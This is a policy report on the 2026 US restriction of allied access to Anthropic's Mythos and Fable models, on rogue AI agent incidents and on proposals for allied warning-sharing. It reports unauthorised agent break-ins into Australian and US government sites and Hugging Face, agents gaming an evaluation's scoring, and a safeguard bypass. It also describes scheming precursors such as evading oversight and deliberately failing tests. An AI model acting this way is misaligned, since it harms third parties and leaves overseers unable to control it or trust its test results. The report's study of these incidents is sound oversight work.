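The order doesn't mention allies. It lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that officials should help to get such tools. It doesn't define "trusted partner", so a British or German agency could qualify if the developer and American officials agreed. That agency might still get the model up to a month after the American government did.

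Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing of new models. The directive that followed ten days later did not strictly contradict the order, because export controls rest on separate laws. But a developer or allied government that had read the order would have had little reason to expect a compulsory licence that month.

On the same day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations could join once they met its security requirements. The company said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand. For a few days, American policy and the company's plans both seemed to be moving towards wider access.

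### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The directive was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

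*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials. The legal basis for applying export controls was uncertain because they are designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border, whereas these models stayed on computers in the United States and foreign customers used them over the internet.

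### What allied governments were told

A search found no public evidence that Washington told any ally about the directive in advance. Officials may have warned allies privately, but Britain at least had not secured an exemption. Keir Starmer's government spent the following days lobbying for one, and a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of it, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Another American official called an exemption even for a G7 ally "completely illogical" in the New York Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026).

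American officials seem to have decided quickly. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one of them told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after officials spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate. A decision made within hours would have left little time to consult anyone abroad, though enough to telephone a few governments as the letter went out.

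According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release. This early access let Britain form its own view of the model, but apparently gave it no say in whether British users could keep using it.

The episode showed that the US government could cut off its closest allies from a frontier model and was willing to refuse them an exemption. This may not be how Washington usually treats allies on AI, since officials were using a new power in a hurry, against a company the administration had quarrelled with before. The episode also reveals little about intelligence channels, where the NSA might have warned its British counterpart about the bypass without mentioning the directive. Outsiders would need to see several more such decisions, or an official account of who called whom that weekend, to learn whether the lack of visible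 consultation was typical.

### The American case for restriction

American officials had evidence that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. The Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, officials could reasonably fear that a better bypass would give the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. If that happened, restricting the model later would not undo the damage.

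There may have been a second reason. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* cites a Semafor report that the White House was partly worried that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If so, the government may have had evidence it could not put in a letter to the company, and the public argument about the bypass covered only part of its case.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeated them. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, argued that the researchers had asked for the kind of help with finding, fixing and testing that defenders need every day. A safeguard strict enough to block such requests would also hinder the people it was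 meant to protect.

The government's decision to restrict access by nationality is hard to justify by the bypass alone, since an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. Yet the directive did not bar American users, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A nationality rule makes more sense if the government was worried about China, but this one was still very broad. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries.

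The refusal to exempt Britain is easier to defend, because Britain had asked for an exemption covering all British nationals and companies, which would have included people no one had vetted. An exemption limited to the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would have been much safer. The Commerce Department took a similar approach two weeks later, when it let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. The press described these organisations as major American firms and government agencies.

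### The allied case for access

Allied governments argued that they needed the models to defend themselves. On 2 June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards. On that estimate, an ally that spent two months negotiating for access would lose a sixth to a third of the head start defenders had.

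But allies can benefit without having the model. If an American software company uses Mythos to find a flaw in its email program, a Munich hospital that uses the program gets the fix with the next update. Direct access matters most for software that no American partner is likely to examine, such as a tax system that the German finance ministry wrote for its own use. Access also does little good if nobody has time to act on the results. Anthropic said that finding flaws was no longer the slowest part of the work, and that defenders were struggling to verify, report and fix the ones already found.

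The other argument was that allies needed access so that they could judge the models for themselves. Without it, they had to rely on Anthropic and the US government, each of which had an obvious interest in its own account. Those accounts conflicted in June, when the government treated the bypass as a danger to national security and Anthropic called it minor.

Suppose Dutch officials start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the bypass was minor. They guess that Anthropic would call it minor 95% of the time if it was, and 70% of the time if it was serious. The company's statement should then raise their estimate only a little:

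0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 0.58, or 58%

Suppose instead that they could have their own staff run a test that gives the answer "minor" 90% of the time when that is true and 20% of the time when it is not. If the test gave that answer, the estimate would rise much further:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) = 0.82, or 82%

The figures are invented, but the difference between the results is the practical value of access. The American government's account deserves the same caution, because officials who had just shut down a model would probably describe the danger as serious.

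After 12 June no ally could run such a test on Fable 5. Dutch officials could still have checked half of Anthropic's claim by trying the same request on other public models, if someone had given them the Amazon researchers' material. Access to the original evidence mattered, as it had with the forged uranium documents before the Iraq war, and the US government's letter to Anthropic included none of that evidence.

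### The open letter and the G7 lunch

Within a week, cyber security experts wrote an open letter asking Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the restrictions. IAPP counted nearly 80 signatories, while the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* gives more than 100, some from allied countries. More people may have signed after the letter first appeared. Leading critics called the decision an own goal that had pushed allies away and weakened their common defence.

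At a summit in France at about the same time, the G7 leaders had a working lunch with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The executives asked for an American-led international coalition that would set binding rules for frontier AI. They wanted the coalition to cover access to advanced models, chip trade controls that exclude adversaries, and cooperation on the risks AI poses in cyber security, bioterrorism and intelligence.

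The leaders could question the developers directly, but the executives' proposal would have left the United States in charge of access. The three companies also had a commercial reason to want common rules, because they lose foreign customers under a sudden ban like the one in June.

### How access returned

Lutnick first relaxed the controls on 26 June, in a letter telling Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5. The German Marshall Fund dates this to 30 June, but Reddie wrote about the letter on 27 June, the day after it was sent. According to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after the American AI institute, CAISI, had reviewed the safeguards. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

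Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the Amazon researchers' technique, and accepted that it would sometimes block harmless requests too. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that the company also promised the US government more early access to models that could affect national security, along with information about bypasses and patterns of misuse. Allied users regained access to Fable 5, but the published terms included no similar promise to any allied government.

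Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. These two cases in one month suggest that American officials were beginning to decide who could use the most capable models, even though early access was supposed to be voluntary under the order of 2 June.

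ENISA still lacked access to Mythos 5 after the controls ended. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the model initially remained open only to approved American organisations, and that Anthropic and the EU argued for months about the nature and scope of access. ENISA waited about 100 days between the offer and its first tests, and the directive was in force for only 18 of them. The directive may have slowed later talks, but most of the delay seems to have had other causes. By contrast, ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its September release, which shows that a developer and a European agency can agree on terms quickly.

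### Ankara and Sydney

A week after the models returned, NATO's leaders met in Ankara. Before the summit, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus, and she expected them to talk on the sidelines instead. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reported both remarks. As the official predicted, the statement gave AI little space: it had one clause on AI and did not mention access.

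This is fairly good evidence for consensus drafting, because a former insider described the mechanism before the result was known. US senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to AI models, so she evidently expected them to raise the issue in private.

Seven weeks later in Sydney, the Five Country ministers discussed the subject more openly. They promised "timely access to frontier models", but this did not commit the United States to consult anyone before imposing another restriction.

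Less than a week after the Sydney meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given the model to American organisations comparable to Britain's AI Security Institute before the release, but not to the institute itself. According to the newspaper, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart.

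The British government answered that its institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The reply is reasonable, because one missing model may be one company's decision. It also shows that the ministers' promise depended on developers, who had not signed anything in Sydney.

Anthropic changed its access rules again on 6 October, announcing that Glasswing members would move into a new programme whose three tiers all include Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic 2026, update to the original announcement). Techzine lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations that Anthropic admitted to Glasswing, so both should now qualify for Mythos 5.1.

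### Europe's own tests and models

The European Commission responded by trying to secure access to American models and by supporting European alternatives. In July it published an action plan on cyber security and AI. The plan includes a blueprint for access to advanced models and a secure platform for testing them, which the Commission wanted to have ready by the end of 2026.

On 2 August, the Commission also gained the power to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act places on the most capable general-purpose models. It had said in the spring that it would use this power to get access to Mythos if necessary, but how far the power reaches is uncertain. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the act, said in April that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the European market, where it would have faced binding obligations. However, EU guidelines count some internal uses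 of a model as placing it on the market, so the Commission might have been able to argue that the act covered Mythos. The Commission has not said whether the new powers influenced Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

ENISA, a relatively small agency, began testing two frontier models within days of each other. It is unclear what the agency would do if it found a serious problem. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA received, and a version with stricter safeguards could seem less capable than the one an American agency had tested.

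Some of the European alternatives were under way before June. The French bank BNP Paribas and the French AI company Mistral had started work on a cyber security model while the EU was still waiting for Mythos. Mistral also works on defence AI with Helsing, a German company. The ban strengthened the case for such projects. The Stack reported that Tom Tugendhat, a British Conservative MP, said Britain could not continue as it was "and remain sovereign". The German Marshall Fund considers full independence from American technology unrealistic and expects Europe to start with national security data. France's domestic intelligence agency, for example, said in June that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier.

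A good European model would let allies keep defending their networks if Washington cut off their access to American models again. It would help much less with assessing the threat from those models. Engineers at Mistral might learn roughly what such models can do by studying their own system, but somebody in Europe would still have to test Mythos to find out whether it has a particular weakness.

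## AI agent incidents of 2026 and which governments were told

On 18 June 2026, while Britain was still asking Washington for access to Anthropic's models, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that nobody had told it to enter. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. Other agents caused similar trouble that year, and when people found out helps to show whether allied channels carry warnings about loss of control.

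### The Medicare portal

The website published statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. It reports that the model lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States).

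The direct harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister and defence minister, compared the portal to a yard with a low fence and was concerned that the agent had climbed the fence without being asked, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, an Associated Press report published by WSVN.

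Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Marles also said the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites, including the health institute's, appeared "entirely normal". The documents released later describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute, so his first account was too reassuring.

The case fits most of the definition of loss of control. The agent acted outside what OpenAI had authorised, and OpenAI could not have stopped it that morning because the company did not notice for almost eight weeks. But there is no evidence that the agent resisted anyone or kept its access afterwards. OpenAI calls such cases "misalignment", meaning that a system takes actions its users did not intend.

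OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time. The gaps are:

Break-in to company record: 54 days

Company record to notice: 29 days

Notice to public announcement: 14 days

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed anything during the first 54 days. OpenAI then chose to wait another 29 days before telling the government. The company said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people even when it has only partial information (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)).

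The delay left a known flaw open for 34 days, until officials took the portal offline on 15 September. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a flaw after it was detected but now take about 10 hours, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report by the news aggregator HeadTopics. The portal held little that an attacker would want, but the same delay could do much more harm at a power grid or a tax office.

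### Nine days inside the Australian government

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and told the Australian Signals Directorate that evening. The directorate, Australia's signals intelligence agency, works with its Five Eyes counterparts. The offices of Albanese, Marles and Burke heard about the incident on 19 September.

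Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government's specialists in AI behaviour, also heard of the case only on 19 September, four days after the country's signals intelligence agency. A ministerial adviser had asked Services Australia that day whether it had involved the institute. The agency's security chief said no, because his team had been trying to get the problem "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective". The adviser suggested briefing the institute early the next week, since people would ask when it had been told.

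OpenAI had viewed the incident similarly. Kwon told the hearing that his colleagues had considered it a technical matter and wanted to contact their "technical counterparties", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both organisations treated the break-in mainly as a software flaw to fix, and neither promptly told people who might have asked why the model had done it.

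The "low" rating was reasonable for the damage to the portal, but it is a poor guide to the danger of the behaviour, because an agent that breaks in to collect routine statistics might do the same to collect secret ones. If officials decide what to share with allies based on the amount of damage, they will probably not share cases like this.

Australian officials also wanted some control over publicity. On 18 September, after news that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents overseas, the security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything about Medicare unless both sides agreed. An affected government may have good reason to keep quiet until it has fixed the flaw, since publicity could attract other attackers.

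### Hugging Face and the American government sites

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review that began with a more serious attack. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Services Australia, by contrast, had not noticed the Medicare break-in before OpenAI's email.

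METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation had taken part. These agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in late September that the attack was still "the most severe event we've seen".

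The cases involving American government sites became public on 25 September. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which relays the New York Times, researchers at the AI lab Transluce said an OpenAI agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights site. Another agent used login details it found online to access public Census Bureau information. Others posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum.

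OpenAI said none of this was a breach and that it had notified the agencies "in recent weeks". The Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also traced uncontrolled activity on sites belonging to the Justice Department and five state governments but could not tie all of it to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.

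Some American politicians saw the activity as more than a computer security problem. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who co-chairs the AI caucus, called it "another example of a loss of human control", according to *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, a CNN report published by CBC Barbados.

Other developers had incidents too. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. The CNN report says Meta and Google have also reported rogue agents, but it gives no dates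 or victims' names.

| Incident | Event in 2026 | Company learned | Affected government told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| US government sites | Summer | Exact date not established | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Private victim; notice to governments not established | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
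| Anthropic's tests | From April | Not established | Not established | 30 July |
| Meta and Google | Not established | Not established | Not established | By late September |

OpenAI now notifies organisations faster. Kwon said the company monitors models in real time during training and that, the week before the hearing, it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg reported on 25 September, in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, that OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities. By the hearing the number was more than 100, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

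OpenAI is checking tests back to November 2025 and expects the review to take months, so other governments may receive notices or may already have received some that haven't been published. Each notice goes to the organisation whose website or service may have been affected. A government that receives one can't tell whether the accident was isolated or one of many unless OpenAI tells it or the recipients share information with each other.

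### Whether an ally knew before 10 September

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in about two weeks before the Five Country ministers met in Sydney on 25–26 August, but their Australian hosts had received no notice of it. It is not established whether a US agency or another ally knew. The hearing was mainly about why Australia had heard so late, and the released documents contain what Australian officials wrote to one another and to OpenAI, so neither would necessarily show what the company had told the US government.

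The notices to American agencies are the closest thing to evidence. "In recent weeks" could mean that they were sent in mid-September or late August. Even an early notice would have been about American websites, but it would have given the official who received it good reason to ask OpenAI whether its agents had also entered allied systems.

Marles met Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics. OpenAI's security team already knew of the break-in, but HeadTopics does not report whether Altman knew or mentioned it. Albanese said there had been no notification until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

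### What allied officials have said since

Marles gave the clearest response from an allied defence minister. He called the Medicare case a warning about technology "being developed without safeguards" and said the agent's behaviour was unintended. In November he was more reassuring, saying a government review had shown that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

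That is hard to reconcile with the failure to detect the agent. Kwon had agreed at the hearing that the breach might have gone unnoticed without OpenAI's email. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the review explains the failure.

NATO's reported remarks in November and December were mainly about hostile states and faster cyber attacks. Its communications agency accepted OpenAI's cyber tools less than eight weeks after Albanese's announcement. The agency may have asked OpenAI about the incidents privately, but they don't come up in the published quotations.

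### Two explanations for the missing warning

One explanation is that forums built to track hostile actors do not look for events like these. The other is that nobody in government had the information to share.

Lack of information is enough to explain why Australia did not mention Medicare in June and August. On 22 June, four days after the break-in, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their warning about faster attacks, and the Australian Signals Directorate announced it on its website. Nothing suggests that the Australian signatory knew an AI agent had entered one of her government's websites.

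It does not explain why the ministers didn't mention the attack on Hugging Face. When they met in Sydney, that attack had been public for almost six weeks, and Anthropic had disclosed its three breaches. Former American officials warned in August that autonomous agents might enter government systems unintentionally, according to *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Yet in the text published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs, the only AI risks the ministers described were those from "malicious actors". METR's detailed findings came out on 26 August, probably too late for the communiqué, but the ministers could have known without them that agents had attacked a company without orders.

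There is also evidence that security bodies pay attention to such events. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate had reminded organisations of its guide to AI agents after a news report about an assistant that misbehaved while booking gym classes. Marles readily recognised the Medicare case as unintended. Security officials seem able to understand such cases once they hear of them, although they usually start by asking who intends harm.

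Governments may be much worse than private labs at finding rogue AI agents. Australian agencies missed the Medicare break-in, while Transluce, a private lab, traced rogue agents back to at least March. But a missed intrusion doesn't prove that nobody was looking, since government agencies miss human hackers too. An AI agent that reads public statistics can also look like an ordinary researcher until it does something forbidden.

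The likeliest account combines the two explanations. Australia had no warning about Medicare to share in August, and the ministers either gave little attention to the public incidents or discussed them privately. Four facts would help to separate the explanations:

- **When OpenAI notified each American agency.** A notice before 25 August would mean that at least one of the five governments had relevant information of its own when the ministers met.
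- **Whether the Sydney briefing papers covered Hugging Face.** If they did, the ministers' staff had noticed the danger and the omission came later. If they didn't, the forum probably wasn't looking for it.
- **Whether any agency had instructions to look for agents acting without a hostile user.** Such instructions from before September would count against the first explanation.
- **Whether the Australian Signals Directorate told its partners between 15 and 24 September.** It knew about the Medicare case for nine days before the public did.

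The last would be the clearest test, because a failure to warn partners could no longer be blamed on a lack of information. If the directorate told the other four countries, the channel works for this kind of warning once a member has one. If it didn't, officials may have thought the incident too minor, wanted to finish investigating, or not seen it as the partners' business. Australia could disclose the date of any message without revealing how the agent got in.

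### The reporting duties that followed

Australia ordered a rapid review on 24 September. In its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked for advice on what AI companies should report, how serious an incident must be to be reported, and how officials should pass the information on. It also linked the review to Australia's work on common international standards for reporting AI safety incidents.

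On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, companies would have to report immediately when their models "go rogue". The recommendation was only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and to create a regulator that can penalise companies. As of November, it had not said how quickly companies would have to report.

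The review also asked officials to consider how to encourage reports of near misses. Such reports would matter for loss of control because an agent that tries to break in and fails may behave as worryingly as one that succeeds. A rule that covered only actual breaches could leave out the failed attempts on the Australian health institute and the American Education Department.

The review also recommended considering a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that company leaders should face criminal liability because their firms are too rich for fines to matter. But the threat of prosecution could make companies slower to admit that something has gone wrong. The review suggested legal protections for those who disclose incidents, similar to Australia's existing limits on how officials may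 use what companies tell them about cyber attacks.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have removed most of the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the Medicare break-in, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that. Under a 48-hour rule, Australia would have heard by about 14 August, eleven days before the ministers met in Sydney. Services Australia might still have rated the incident "low" and not told any of the ministers.

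## Proposals for sharing frontier AI warnings among governments

A reporting duty like the one Australia is considering would require a company to report incidents to one government. That government could still choose not to tell its allies, and the company might not have to report a dangerous ability that had not caused an incident. Five proposals published between 2024 and 2026 address parts of this problem. Two concern what AI institutes should tell one another, two would have allies assess or build frontier AI together, and one would create a forum for disputes over access.

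### Warnings before a model's release

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers promised to give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, safety details that they couldn't publish. They didn't specify which details they would share or when. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) found that other rules and promises were similarly vague and that information usually arrived late. For example, OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024 but didn't publish the accompanying safety document until August.

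Pistillo and Stix, who work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, want developers to report "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous, some of which depend on others. Developers and institutes would agree on the precursors to each dangerous ability and arrange them in zones leading to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

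Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers. In simplified form, the model gets closer to the red line as it becomes able to:

1. reason that people may oversee it;
2. reason that its goals differ from theirs and that it could pursue them covertly;
3. reason that it needs to evade or weaken their oversight;
4. hide its goals or deliberately do badly in tests;
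5. do the same under strong oversight;
6. manipulate tests without anyone noticing.

A developer whose tests revealed a precursor would immediately report it to its national AI institute. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the findings approached the red line, and could classify it. It would then alert other institutes that could keep the information secure. For those that couldn't receive the full report, it could write what intelligence agencies call a "tearline", a passage that gives the substance of a secret report without its sources or methods.

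### What each recipient would learn

Suppose an American developer is testing a model that it plans to release on 1 June. On 1 March the model runs a simulated power grid, and its written reasoning includes a plan to hide a risky shortcut from the engineers overseeing it. On 20 March the model deliberately fails a hacking test after reading that a high score would delay its release.

The table shows who would hear about this under the zone scheme. It assumes that Britain has an agreement with the United States to receive secrets of this kind and that Japan does not. The timings and classifications are invented, because Pistillo and Stix set no deadline in days and didn't assign a classification to each zone.

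| Recipient | After 1 March: the model considers hiding its plan | After 20 March: the model deliberately fails a test |
|---|---|---|
| American institute | Full report the same day, in confidence | Full report the same day, for staff with security clearance |
| British institute | Alert within days, with the test method | Alert over a classified channel, with the test method |
| Japanese institute | Alert within days, with the test method | Tearline: a model in development can hide its abilities, so low scores need rechecking |
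| New Zealand's government | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| The public | Nothing before release | Nothing before release |

The tearline would help Japan even without the details, because Japanese testers could recheck models that had scored suspiciously low. New Zealand doesn't belong to the institutes' network, so it would depend on a Five Eyes partner to pass on the warning, and that partner would need American permission. Defence ministries would learn of the warning only if their own country's institute told them.

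Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, would give Japan much less. For each kind of information, Thurnherr asks whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak could help someone to build or misuse a more capable model. The British and American institutes would then follow three rules:

- **Share by default:** testing standards, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident.
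- **Decide case by case:** detailed test methods, forecasts, and the results of pre-release tests once the model is public.
- **Withhold by default:** pre-release results before the model is public, access to unreleased models, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

Under these rules, the Japanese institute would normally learn nothing about either finding until June at the earliest. The British and American institutes could still share withheld material with particular allies outside the network.

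The two proposals conflict over timing. Pistillo and Stix argue that a warning at release often comes too late for anyone to prepare. Thurnherr worries that companies may stop cooperating with institutes that pass on too much, and most institutes can't force them to cooperate. That is a good reason to withhold a test method, but a weaker reason to withhold a one-sentence tearline that doesn't name the company.

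### Joint assessment and joint development

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger coalition effort. The US government would take formal responsibility for evaluating both what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models and the danger of losing control of a highly capable model. It would do this work with allies. Few other security proposals give loss of control as much prominence as hostile use.

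Evaluators would work inside AI companies and protect the companies' commercial secrets. They could pass relevant findings to regulators but would not be regulators. They would also build dangerous models to learn what an enemy could do, which would require strict secrecy. Zelikow and colleagues wanted governments to always know enough about the most advanced models to decide when to take extraordinary measures, and they set no reporting threshold.

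One proposal describes three circles of cooperation. The smallest would be built around the British and American institutes and add allies that were "ready, willing, and able". Five Eyes countries would not all join automatically, because that alliance grew out of a need to share signals intelligence. A larger circle would include the countries that supply AI chips and a wider community of institutes, and China could take part in some of its discussions. The widest would share scientific findings with the rest of the world.

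Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would pay for one very large computing centre on American soil and train frontier models there. A close precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with money from several allies, who got limited access to it. Belfield suggests starting with a pilot and bringing in private companies' own projects later.

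Partners in the project would learn about a model because they had helped to pay for it, whether or not it had crossed a danger threshold. The project would have to tell them when a training run would start, how long it would last, and what computing power and data it would use. There would also be risk assessments before training and tests before release. Belfield expects the US government would make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. Partners could object, or withdraw and take their money and expertise with them.

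### A transatlantic working group

After the June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models, the German Marshall Fund proposed a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over AI export controls before they caused more friction. The group would build on a cyber security agreement that the United States and the EU have promised to pursue under their trade deal, and on two existing technology initiatives, the Trusted Tech Alliance and Pax Silica.

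Allies would have some influence in such a group. The German Marshall Fund points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the AI industry, so export controls on frontier AI won't work without them. It considers the existing international export control groups too slow, because they have many members, decide by consensus and take a long time to update their lists.

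The proposal is the least detailed of the five. It doesn't specify who would report what, what threshold would trigger a report, or what secrecy rules would apply. The group could adopt a simple rule that a government must notify the others before it cuts off their access to a model, but the German Marshall Fund did not propose one.

### The June directive and the Medicare access

The schemes for sharing test results would not have helped much in June, because an ally can know a great deal about a model without knowing what Washington plans to do with it. Britain's institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, but this gave Britain no public warning of the directive. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, so its staff may have known about it in advance, but neither scheme would have required them to tell anyone.

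A joint assessment might have helped Britain. American intelligence agencies had early access to the models, according to The Decoder. If British evaluators had worked beside them, they might have seen the Amazon researchers' findings and guessed that some restriction was likely. Belfield's proposed partnership comes closest to guaranteeing notice, since partners would expect it, but the decision was so quick that notice might have come only hours ahead.

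Pistillo and Stix's zone scheme excludes incidents that happen after a model's release, but it could still cover the Medicare case because the OpenAI agent was an unreleased model in an internal test. If OpenAI had told the American institute as soon as it recorded the break-in, and the institute had alerted its Australian counterpart, Australia could have heard up to 29 days sooner. However, the scheme is for reporting models' abilities, not their victims, so the alert might have told Australian officials that a model had broken into a website without mentioning that the website was theirs.

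| Proposal | Notice of the June directive? | Australia told sooner about Medicare? | What the answers assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone taxonomy (Pistillo and Stix) | No | Possibly, by up to 29 days | OpenAI treats the break-in as a precursor and names the website |
| Three tiers (Thurnherr) | No | Probably not | Institutes withhold the case as they would a cyber incident at a company |
| Joint assessment (Zelikow and colleagues) | Possibly for Britain, but not for most allies | Possibly | Evaluators see both cases promptly, and Australia belongs to the smallest circle |
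| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Probably, perhaps only hours ahead | Possibly | Both companies develop their models inside the partnership, and Washington keeps its promise to notify |
| Transatlantic group (German Marshall Fund) | Possibly | No | Members add a rule on advance notice; Australia is not a member |

Only the partnership had much chance of shortening the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the break-in, because staff at a shared computing centre might have noticed the agent's traffic. But setting up the partnership would take a lot of work for one earlier warning. Australia is considering a reporting duty, which would be simpler, but allies would still need a separate channel to tell other governments to check their records for the same agent.

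### Objections to new channels

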